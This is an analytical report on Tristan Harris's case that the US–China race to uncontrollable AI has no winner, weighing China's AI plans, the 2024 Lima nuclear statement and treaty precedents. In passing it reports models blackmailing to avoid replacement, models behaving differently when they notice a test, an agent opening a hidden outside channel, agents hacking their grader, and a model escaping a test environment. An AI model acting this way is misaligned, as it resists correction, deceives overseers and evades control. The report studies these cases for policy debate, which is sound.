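# Tristan Harris on the US–China AI race and international coordination

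## The argument that beating China to uncontrollable AI is no win, 2023 to 2025

Tristan Harris is an American critic of the technology industry and a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harm digital products do to society. Since 2023 he has spoken mostly about the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI. He argues that this race leads to uncontrollable AI, meaning AI whose makers cannot reliably direct, correct or stop it, and that a country gains nothing by building it before its rival. He also argues that China's government wants such AI less than Americans assume, and that the two countries can agree on limits, as they did over nuclear weapons in November 2024.

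The leading companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some want to go further and build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Much of the dispute over Harris's argument is about how much either would benefit the first country to have it, and how likely that country would be to keep control of it.

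### From social media to AI

Harris studied computer science at Stanford and joined Google when it bought Apture, a small company he had founded. In November 2025 he told the podcast host Steven Bartlett that a colleague on the Gmail team had casually suggested making phones buzz at every new email (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). Harris wrote a slide deck of more than 130 pages on Google's responsibility for people's attention. The deck spread through the company, and he stayed on as a "design ethicist". He later became widely known through the Netflix documentary about social media *The Social Dilemma*. He has hardly changed his explanation of what went wrong with social media since then. He argues that firms that earn money by holding attention will compete to hold it, whatever their designers intend.

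Tristan Harris came late to AI. He told the writer and podcaster Sam Harris in April 2026 that at a conference in 2015 he was frustrated that people worried about AI when social media was already doing damage (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). In January 2023, acquaintances inside the AI companies called to tell him that a large jump in capability was coming and that the race between their employers was out of control. He and his co-founder Aza Raskin interviewed about a hundred people in the field and gave a talk, *The AI Dilemma*, in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

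That September he attended the Senate's first AI Insight Forum, a meeting of senators with technology executives, union leaders and outside experts. According to Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*, Harris said that everyone present, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, raised a hand when Senator Chuck Schumer asked whether the government needed to regulate AI. Harris said that unless something mitigated the race between the companies, "it will end in tragedy". He described a "race to release" in which, once one company releases a new capability, such as copying a voice from three seconds of sound, the others have to release theirs.

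In those remarks Harris was describing a race between companies, but by October 2025 he was putting China first. In GZERO Media's *The risks of reckless AI rollout with Tristan Harris*, the host, political scientist Ian Bremmer, asked him what could plausibly limit the harm from AI. Harris began with "the race with China, and reframing what that race is", because fear of losing to China is the usual reason for refusing every other restraint.

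### Why American leaders say the country must win

By then he had many statements to argue against. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the full text in The Spectator. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of 23 July describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In a passage quoted by Asia Times, the plan argues that whoever has the biggest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

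People who talk about beating China do not all mean the same thing by winning. Transformer reports that officials under President Biden came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. That belief motivated their export controls, which since 2022 have barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Several of Trump's advisers do not think of the race as having such an end point. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. Harris's argument applies directly to the Biden-era view but barely to Sacks's, because Sacks wants market share and would lose little if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

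Companies that worried about safety also wanted to win the race. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the AI developer Anthropic that December, criticized the Biden administration for acting too slowly to extend America's lead and said access to advanced chips was the main controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap.

### The argument step by step

Harris gave Bartlett a full version of the argument, starting with the builders' belief that AGI could do the work of strategists, programmers, scientists and traders. They therefore think its first owner would gain an economic, scientific and military advantage at once, and that the others might never catch up. Compared with that, lost jobs and security holes look minor to the people making the decisions. Harris said the competition pushes each of them "to take the most shortcuts, to care the least about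 safety or security".

Harris told another podcaster, Chris Williamson, that good intentions don't exempt a company from competitive pressure, in an April 2026 interview that The Singju Post (2026) also transcribed. He said Anthropic wants to be the careful company, but if it releases weaker models, or releases them later, it loses users, investors and its place in policy discussions. Its caution then protects no one, because it has dropped out of the race.

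To support his claim that AI is uncontrollable, Harris most often cites a test in which Anthropic let a model read a fictional company's emails. The model learned that the company planned to replace it and that an executive was having an affair, and it resorted to blackmail. Leading models from other developers did the same in 79 to 96 percent of trials. The test is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the testers designed the situation to leave the model few alternatives. Harris told Sam Harris that Anthropic had since trained away much of the behaviour, but that newer models more often notice a test and adjust their conduct, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. By then he had a better example from the Chinese company Alibaba. He said that a model in training there had, without prompting, opened a hidden channel to the outside world and begun mining cryptocurrency.

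Cases like these show that developers do not fully control the models they already have. The cases do not settle whether anyone could, given time, control a much more capable model, and the "no win" conclusion depends on that.

Harris's most original argument is about how people respond to all this. He told Bartlett that they agree the world should slow down, then object that China will build it anyway. He calls this a swap, because they wanted to slow uncontrollable AI but now fear that China will have AI that obeys its owners. If American developers cannot control what they are making, he sees no reason to think Chinese developers can. "In the race between the US and China, AI will win," he told Sam Harris. He also borrowed a parable from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in which the Britons after Rome hired Saxon mercenaries to fight their wars and the Saxons took over the country.

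The swap exposes a contradiction only in someone who is sure that AI will escape control. If the odds are even, coming first makes no difference in the half of cases where control fails, but an enormous difference in the rest. Being first then looks like the better bet at almost any odds. Sam Harris made roughly this case when he said that a two-month lead could amount to winning the world if the machine served its developer well enough. Tristan Harris asked in return how likely such control was. More importantly, he said a little later that developers would be on track to control AI if they were going "slow and steady", and that the race has them doing the opposite. His argument therefore depends on the claim that racing makes control less likely. If racing doesn't change the odds of control, trying to come first still makes sense, but if it lowers them far enough, the expected value of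 coming first falls faster than the chance of doing so rises.

### Does the social media comparison hold?

Harris usually uses social media as his example of how a country can win the race to a technology and still be harmed by it. He told Bremmer that America beat China to social media and became "radically weaker" as a result. He told Bartlett that the harms were an anxious and depressed generation, a polarised public and a falling ability to concentrate. On this view, the real winner is the country that governs a technology best.

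Part of this argument is sound. The inventor of a technology can suffer from it, and competition can lead well-meaning firms to outcomes none of them chose. A platform that gave up autoplaying video, for example, would have lost viewers to the platforms that kept it.

The social media comparison is poor evidence about control, though. Harris calls recommendation systems misaligned AI, but they held users' attention, as the companies rewarded them for doing, and the companies could have changed them at any time. The failure was in governing systems that were fairly controllable. Harris also doesn't consider what would have happened if the United States had come second. The harm came from using social media, and Americans would have used it anyway, as the success of the Chinese-built TikTok in the United States suggests. The country might have had the same unhappy teenagers, with the platforms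 under foreign ownership as well. Harris leaves out the profits from social media, and he treats as settled how much of young people's distress it caused, which psychologists still dispute.

Bartlett raised a different objection, that somebody has to reach AGI before a country can govern it well. "Well, or you don't," Harris replied. He said countries could instead compete over narrow AI for schools, farms and factories, as he believes China already does. His answer depends on a factual claim about China, and social media has no bearing on that claim.

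### What shared fear changes

Harris describes AI as a confrontation with game theory. A simple example, using scores invented by this report's author rather than Harris, shows how far his argument applies. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each country scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 when they could have scored 3.

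Now suppose that any racing, by one country or both, carries a chance *p* of a disaster that leaves each country with −10 instead of its usual payoff. If the rival holds back, a country can expect 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 4 − 14*p*, from racing and 3 from holding back, so holding back is better once *p* exceeds 1/14, about 7%. If the rival races, the risk is the same whatever the country does. It can then expect 2 − 12*p* from racing and 1 − 11*p* from holding back, so racing is still better for any *p* below 1.

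| Outcome for one country | No risk | 10% risk if anyone races |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2.6 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.8 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | −0.1 |

If the risk is above 7%, neither country gains by breaking a deal that the other is keeping, but below that level both are tempted to cheat. In *The AI Doc* (2026), a Democracy Now! broadcast of 8 October 2026 about a documentary in which he appears, Harris said that the race changes as soon as "the fear of all of us losing" outgrows "the fear of me losing to you". The example supports this for a deal but not for holding back alone, because two frightened countries that distrust each other will still race. The fear also has to be mutual. A country that puts the risk at 2% expects 3.72 from racing alone, more than the 3 it would get from restraint, so it will race however worried its rival is.

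Harris also thinks the AI race differs from the nuclear standoff, in which each side knew the other wanted to avoid war. He told Sam Harris that some heads of AI companies have half accepted the end of humanity so long as the machine that replaces it is theirs, an end of the world that "has your logo on it". This is a claim about their psychology, and he supports it with little more than private conversations and a remark or two by Musk. If he is right, it matters a good deal, because the threshold would rise from 7% to 25% for a builder who scored the disaster at 0 instead of −10.

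The example understates his case by assuming that one racer is as dangerous as two, whereas his own account of shortcuts implies that a second racer adds danger. If a rival racing alone creates a 10% risk, a country does better to stay out when its own entry would raise the risk above 17.5%.

### The case against him

The arguments above depend on the risk being large, and many people think it is small. In *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, the technology writer Paris Marx, whom Amy Goodman interviewed for Goodman (2026), says that "a mix of science fiction and delusion" distracts from the damage AI is doing now. Marx still wants regulation, but of those current harms. Tristan Harris has handled doubters badly, making accusations that don't bear on whether they are wrong. When Sam Harris asked him how well-informed people, among them the AI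 pioneer Yann LeCun, could be so unworried, he said that some of them were lying and that others made their living from optimism.

Others accept the risk of uncontrollable AI but also fear Chinese dominance as a grave harm in itself. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, reports his view that AI could support a "global totalitarian dictatorship" in which the state has access to everything anyone does or says. In the example, we can represent this fear by lowering the value of holding back alone from 1 to −5. The 7% threshold stays the same because it concerns a rival who really does hold back, but trusting a rival who cheats now does more harm. So the worse one thinks Chinese dominance would be, the more any deal needs verification, meaning ways for each party to check on the other. Harris partly concedes the point, telling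 Bremmer that the United States should keep its military on a par with China's and go on building narrow AI for industry.

A third reply uses Harris's own premise against him. If control takes time to learn, only a country with a lead has time to spare for safety. Scott Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimated both the American lead and the cost of safety laws. He reckoned that the United States had ten times China's computing power, which he equated with a lead of one to two years. The laws under discussion, such as California's SB 53, make large developers publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. He thought the testing might cost $25 million, against $25 billion or more to train an upcoming model. People at AI companies told him that delay and extra staff would bring the total nearer 1% of training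 costs, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of rules. On these figures, an American model that could have been 10 times the size of China's best would be 9.8 times the size.

By Alexander's figures, chip sales matter far more. America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without chip smuggling and 10 times as much with it, but the ratio could fall to about 2 if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips. Alexander was not sure that safety rules slow America down relative to China at all, since rules that make companies secure their data centres also keep Chinese spies out. His arithmetic refutes the claim that testing and disclosure would let China win the race, but it does not cover a slowdown. He said only that most people who want a pause want a mutual one.

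### Amodei's slowdown and the answers to it

Ten months later, in September 2026, the head of a leading AI company asked for a slowdown. IFP, a Washington think tank, records that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round, until people are no longer needed. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that such a swarm could take over the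 internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, a step Anthropic adopted immediately. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones to the extent anyone can verify it. He does not intend to stop training models. He wrote that calls to slow down in 2023 "made little sense" because models then were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

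This is strong support for the middle of Harris's argument, and it comes from someone with strong commercial reasons to deny it. Amodei accepts that competition makes the risks worse and that control is lagging behind capability. He disagrees with Harris about the American lead. That May, Anthropic had written that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", and Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would come "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That promise is hard to reconcile with Alexander's estimate. If the lead is one to two years, American companies that slow down by that much while China does not could lose all of it.

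Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, made this complaint within days and sided with Trump, who had been posting that week about what winning would mean. Leavy thinks the US would be holding back while China races, and in that case the numbers in the example support his view. They don't support it if China would hold back too, so it matters to find out what China intends.

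Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to who would decide. He agreed that an unrestrained commercial race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but noted that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk had both welcomed the plan. Their support can count in its favour, but a slowdown that leading companies agree among themselves may also protect their position. Amodei has since moved some way towards Karpf. His follow-up essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sets out principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei still asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. An American statute also would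 not bind Chinese developers, so Leavy's complaint will apply until Beijing accepts something similar.

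## What Harris said about China's AI priorities in late 2025, and the evidence

Leavy's complaint assumes that China is racing toward the same goal as the United States. Harris disputed this in two interviews in late 2025. In October he told Bremmer, in the GZERO Media interview, that Western companies are obsessed with an "almost religious idea of building a God in a box", meaning AGI or superintelligence. He said China was racing to put AI into factories, manufacturing and medicine because it wanted a more productive economy. He called this "the main thing that they're focused on", so he did not rule out other ambitions.

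He returned to the subject in *America and China Are Racing to Different AI Futures*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode of 18 December 2025. His guests were Selina Xu, a technology analyst who has written about Chinese AI with former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Harris opened with the "missile gap" of the Cold War. In 1957 the Gaither Report warned Washington that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and sped up the American missile build-up after he won. According to Harris, the report credited the Soviets with hundreds of intercontinental missiles when they had four. He fears that Americans are now making the same mistake about Chinese AI.

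The comparison is a fair warning against building weapons based on a guess, but the history supports Harris's case less than he suggests. Better information about a rival does not necessarily stop a race that has already begun. American satellites had largely disproved the missile gap by late 1961, and the United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles.

### AI Plus and the case that China wants applications

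Xu said the most persistent American misconception is that both countries are racing to AGI. Her main evidence was that AI Plus, China's national plan from August 2025 for using AI across the economy and government, does not mention AGI. "They aren't trying to build AGI. They're trying to make a profit," she said, though she warned that outsiders cannot know exactly what China's top leaders think.

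She is right about the text. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated, covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Under the plan, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". The plan never defines the penetration rate, so officials will have some freedom to decide whether they have met the targets.

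On the podcast, Harris described this approach as "applied, narrow, practical AI". It is applied, but much of it is not narrow, and a country can pursue very capable AI for its factories without using the word AGI. Agents are general-purpose software, and the plan also calls for new model architectures and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A follow-up plan for industry, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), calls for three to five general-purpose large models to be used deeply in manufacturing.

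Sheehan's evidence concerned officials' incentives. He said the central government tells local officials who want to subsidise an AI company to pick an application that makes sense in their area. Harris recalled Sheehan describing the Communist Party as a big human resources department that grades officials on how well they meet such goals. But the consultant Kendra Schaefer writes in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of specialists, that local governments had also raced to build data centres to hit their targets, often without regard to demand. Officials were therefore seeking computing capacity too, although scattered data centres are poorly suited to training a very large model.

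Sheehan then argued that China could hardly run a secret crash programme alongside AI Plus, because export controls, though leaky, have left it short of advanced chips. Even if China had five million of the best chips, which he thought was probably too generous an estimate, a government that wanted them for a Manhattan Project would not be telling every province to use them up in hospitals and factories. He conceded that this depends on how many chips such a project would need.

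He also would not rule out that the state was slowly hoarding chips in a bunker in western China. Xu replied that either the intelligence agencies or Nvidia, the American company that makes the chips, would notice smuggling on the necessary scale. That is probably true of the total, but Washington can know that chips are being smuggled without knowing who has them all. On Scott Alexander's figures, smuggled chips would supply about two thirds of the computing power China adds in 2026.

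The last piece of evidence was a shortage of funding. Sheehan said that Chinese venture capital had fallen every year since 2021, even for AI, and that the property crash had left local governments short of cash. Xu said that funding for training frontier models had largely dried up, and that most of what remained went to applications. This evidence was soon out of date. In March 2026, Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, reported that major banks were sharply increasing their lending to technology firms. The model developers Zhipu and MiniMax had sold shares to the public, and Moonshot was expected to follow.

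### What China's rules regulate

Harris says the real contest is over who is better at "applying and governing" AI, and he thinks China is ahead in important ways. He gave his best-known example on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2022, when he said that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, showed children under 14 science experiments and educational videos and limited them to 40 minutes a day.

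His example in the GZERO interview was chatbots that form intimate relationships with children. Bremmer said China wasn't deploying AI in that way, and Harris agreed. They were wrong. AI Plus promotes AI for "companionship", and the State Council lists emotional comfort among its uses. However, China does regulate such products. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules that would require a person to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide.

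The main rules on AI in general are these:

| Rule and date | Main requirements | Chief concern |
|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis, January 2023 | Providers label synthetic media that could mislead, check users' identities and block illegal content | Deepfakes, fraud and censorship |
| Generative AI, August 2023 | Public services uphold "core socialist values" and use lawful training data; those able to sway public opinion undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms | Largely censorship, with some protection of privacy and against discrimination |
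| Labelling, September 2025 | AI-generated content carries visible labels and hidden metadata | Deception |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Developers improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour; users keep the final decision | Safety, including loss of control |

Sheehan told Harris that China has many more AI rules than the United States, and that they were "mostly centered around content control" but starting to go further. The rules on generative AI do not apply to systems that are not offered to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model for its own use without breaking those rules. No rule in the table limits how capable a model may be.

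Guidance on loss of control is more explicit. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces it to a September 2024 safety framework, which warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. A year later the regulator added a scenario in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence before doing so. These frameworks are advisory, and Chinese standards allow outside safety assessments but don't require developers to commission them. Officials also seem to have been unsure what to think, as a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* describes the attitude he met in Beijing's policy circles in September 2025 as "we don't know what we think about it". China has since set up a working group on technical standards for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab.

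Sheehan supplied a further qualification to Harris's praise for Chinese deployment. In the years when mobile payments made life in China so convenient, facial recognition also arrived at the gates of ordinary housing estates. AI Plus continues in this direction, with AI for public security and for the "precise identification of information" online. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes a government that wants wide use of AI it can "monitor and steer". Harris said that the West would never want such surveillance, but some of what he admires as good governance comes from the same wish for control.

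### DeepSeek and the Chinese laboratories

DeepSeek is the strongest evidence against Harris's picture. Its January 2025 model came close to the best American models at a much lower reported cost. Sheehan said that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, believes in AGI and expects computing power to matter a great deal in reaching it, much as Altman does. Harris himself raised the most awkward fact for his view: China had begun tracking DeepSeek's employees and their passports, much as a state might treat nuclear scientists. Travel limits prove little on their own, because they could mean that the government sees the company as part of a secret programme or, equally, that it fears losing talent and trade secrets.

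Sheehan replied that Liang's beliefs do not set national policy. He thinks Americans greatly exaggerate how far Xi Jinping directs Chinese AI. For example, Tencent, the owner of WeChat, disliked all the talk of deepfakes and promoted the more flattering term "deep synthesis" until officials adopted it as the name of their rule. Senior leaders can stop something they know about and oppose, but most of the time they have no view on the details.

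This reply also weakens Harris's comparison. If Xi does not direct the laboratories, a government plan for factories is poor evidence of what they are trying to build. Harris compares American companies with Chinese government policy, and the contrast shrinks when companies are compared with companies and policy with policy. The economist Martin Chorzempa notes in the DigiChina forum that China's Five-Year Plan and Trump's AI Action Plan both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and call for its faster development and spread. Sacks, who is interested in market share, might have liked much of AI Plus. Among the companies, DeepSeek looks fairly similar to an American laboratory, though it has fewer chips.

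### How official language changed in 2026

Xu was right that AI Plus does not mention AGI, but China's next major plan does. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", as translated in AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", which doesn't imply a machine that matches people. Johanna Costigan, who prefers that reading in the DigiChina forum, points out that the government's work report for the year left the term out. She infers that Beijing considers such AI worth researching over the long term. The plan as a whole still follows AI Plus closely.

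China also has an institute devoted to general AI, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its director, Zhu Songchun, sits on the country's top political advisory body and presented the programme behind People's Daily's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). Chinese officials are evidently interested in general AI as well as enthusiastic about AI in factories.

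Official warnings have become stronger too. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with the researcher Zeng Yi under the headline "Better slow than sorry". In July, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. It adds that the article did not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as only the journal's own view.

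Other officials worry about more familiar risks. In a September article on AI, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed deepfakes and influence operations first and cyberattacks second, and did not mention extinction, as Thorbecke (2026) noted in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*. Jobs have also become a higher priority. In early 2024, Chinese scholars at a dialogue that Sheehan helped to run ranked unemployment second to last among about eight AI risks. By June 2026, the State Council was ordering officials to track the jobs that AI creates and destroys, as Stan (2026) reports in *China's five-year plan targets AI's impact on jobs*. Harris's argument depends on China's leaders fearing uncontrollable AI, but there is little evidence so far that they fear it as much as unrest.

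Chinese AI companies have grown more ambitious. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". From such statements, jacquesthibs concludes that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, Harris's description of China as having little interest in the "god in a box" fits its government in 2025 better than its AI companies in late 2026.

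### Choice or lack of chips?

It is hard to infer China's intent from AI Plus. A government that preferred useful AI to AGI would spread its chips across the economy and reward efficient models, but a government that wanted AGI and couldn't get enough chips might do the same.

The shortage is real. In the DigiChina forum, Schaefer reads the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 as an attempt to get more work out of the hardware China already has, because export controls limit what it can add. The plan would pool computing power nationally, send work to underused data centres and move companies onto large cloud services, which waste fewer chips. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) gives the official total for the country's AI computing capacity in June as 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). If that figure counts 16-bit operations,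 a common convention, it equals the capacity of about 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 design, shared among all the country's users.

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. The best Chinese models trail the leading American ones by some months. Rapley (2026) wrote in September, in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, that Chinese models were catching up, although recursive self-improvement did not look imminent in China. Chinese models are also hard to contain, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British government test environment. China's supply of domestic chips is also improving. Charles Sun of Yale, also writing in the DigiChina forum, reports that Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips and that Zhipu has adapted its models to run on Huawei's. Even a domestic chip used only to serve users can free an Nvidia chip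 for training.

The best evidence that China chose its AI priorities is that it turned chips down. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, mentions that China refused to buy Nvidia's H20 even after the Trump administration allowed its sale. A government racing to AGI as fast as it could would presumably have taken every chip on offer. But the H20 was deliberately weakened, and refusing it helped Chinese chipmakers. The decision suggests that Beijing puts self-reliance ahead of speed, which is compatible with a longer race.

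The timing, however, suggests that export controls contributed to China's emphasis on deployment. AI Safety in China notes that the previous Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, and that the emphasis on deployment came after export controls were introduced. But ChatGPT and its Chinese imitators also appeared in that period and gave the government much more to deploy, so the controls may not be the main cause. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* cites both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. Most plausibly, the government emphasizes applications mainly by choice, while the laboratories hold back mainly because they lack chips. Nobody has yet seen what Beijing would do if a Chinese company had the computing power for superintelligence and asked for permission to build it.

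Harris's argument depends on whether China's restraint is a choice or the result of a chip shortage. If it is a choice, China would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence, and America could slow down with less fear of being overtaken. If it comes from a shortage, it will last only as long as the shortage does. Sheehan's case against a secret crash programme relies on export controls, a policy that grew out of the race Harris wants to end. On 8 December 2025, after Harris had recorded the podcast but before it came out, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but far ahead of the H20. The more such chips China buys or makes, the less its emphasis on factories in 2025 will help predict what it does next.

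## The case for US–China agreements, from the 2024 nuclear statement to AI red lines

If China emphasizes factories partly because it is short of chips, Harris cannot count on that emphasis to last, and the two governments would need to agree on limits. His main evidence that they can agree is a commitment Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024.

### The Lima statement

The White House (2024) reported that the two presidents had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's official summary of the meeting contained the same commitment on nuclear weapons.

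Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and the officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That year each country also co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but China had never done so before the 2024 commitment, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later called the 2024 commitment "relatively low-hanging fruit" in PBS's *Fmr National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*, but said it took nearly a year to negotiate because China had never before made an agreement with the United States on AI and nuclear weapons. He wanted Trump and Xi to build on it in 2026.

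The statement is not binding. The presidents signed no treaty and set up no way for either country to check the other's compliance. Inspectors would struggle to check such a promise anyway, because it concerns who makes a decision inside a chain of command.

The Lima statement also leaves out most of what AI might do in a nuclear crisis. A president who has minutes to respond to an attack relies on what the warning system shows. If an AI program misreads the sensors and reports missiles that aren't there, a human still decides, but based on false information. The Pentagon's 2022 policy is broader and requires a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. Two days after the Lima meeting, General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, described how AI could make the nuclear forces more efficient, according to a speaker at *PONI Live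 Debate*, an event at the Washington think tank CSIS. The Lima statement did not rule out the uses he described.

### Harris's version of the meeting

In the December 2025 podcast, it was Xu who brought up the 2024 nuclear statement from Lima, as one of several things on which the two countries could agree. By April 2026, Tristan Harris was using it as a main example, and he told Sam Harris that Xi had personally asked for the item at the last minute. In The Singju Post's transcript, he describes the result as a promise by both governments not to use AI in nuclear command and control. He told Williamson much the same story.

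He got several things wrong. He thought the meeting was in San Francisco, probably confusing it with the one in Woodside. He also described the commitment as much broader than it was, since command and control includes warning and communications systems, which the presidents did not address. The last-minute request is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's year of negotiation. In May 2024, a State Department official, Paul Dean, had also publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise as the three Western nuclear powers. Xi may still have asked at the end to put the issue on the agenda, but Harris gives no source.

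Harris says a Chinese leader was so worried about AI that he pressed for a limit himself, but the record suggests that China took a long time to accept a limit the Americans already wanted. Even so, the two countries reached an agreement while quarrelling over export controls, which Xi criticised at the same meeting. The agreement required little of them, since neither had said it wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war, whereas many people in both countries do want superintelligence.

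### How well do his other precedents fit?

Harris's favorite precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the agreement to phase out the chemicals, mainly CFCs, that were destroying the ozone layer. He has misstated the number of countries involved. In August 2025 he put it at 139, according to Hollywood Entertainment News' *The World's Toast If We Don't Team Up* (2025). He said 190 on his own podcast a few weeks later, and the notes to Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025) correct this to 198, adding that all 198 "UN member nations" had met in Montreal. The United Nations had only 159 members in 1987. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the protocol that September, and it has since grown to 198 parties. The small number of original signatories is more encouraging for AI, because it means that a couple of dozen governments could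 start and the rest could join later.

Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) explains why countries joined the Montreal Protocol. The protocol set binding schedules, with more time for developing countries, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A fund then helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. This mattered to China and India, which were sceptical at first. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Susan Solomon* (2023), the atmospheric chemist recalls that American consumers had already destroyed the market for the chemicals, which pushed manufacturers to look for alternatives.

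AI has no such substitute. Harris proposes narrow AI for schools and factories, but that would not satisfy anyone who wants a superintelligence for the power it might bring. He admitted to Bartlett that agreement gets harder the closer a technology is to "the center of GDP", and that AI is harder to agree on than fossil fuels because it also brings scientific and military advantages (The Singju Post). Montreal's trade restrictions may be the most useful part to copy, since a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and governments could withhold them from countries that refused to join.

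Harris also asked Xu and Sheehan whether the two countries could make something like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. He likes to recall that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, said in 1965 that it was 20 years too late to stop nuclear weapons spreading. Five countries had them then, and nine do now. But under the treaty those five could keep their bombs, while everyone else was to do without. Harris wants the two leading powers to give something up themselves, so the arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer match. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* points out that the bomb gave its owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. That difference helps Harris's case, though the speaker concedes that AI also has a much bigger market.

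Permissive action links are a better precedent than either treaty. They are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code. American engineers developed them, though Harris describes them as a case of American and Soviet scientists working together. The Kennedy administration then let the Soviet Union learn the basic idea, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. This required no treaty or inspectors. A similar step today might be for an American laboratory to publish a way of detecting deception in AI models so that Chinese laboratories could use it.

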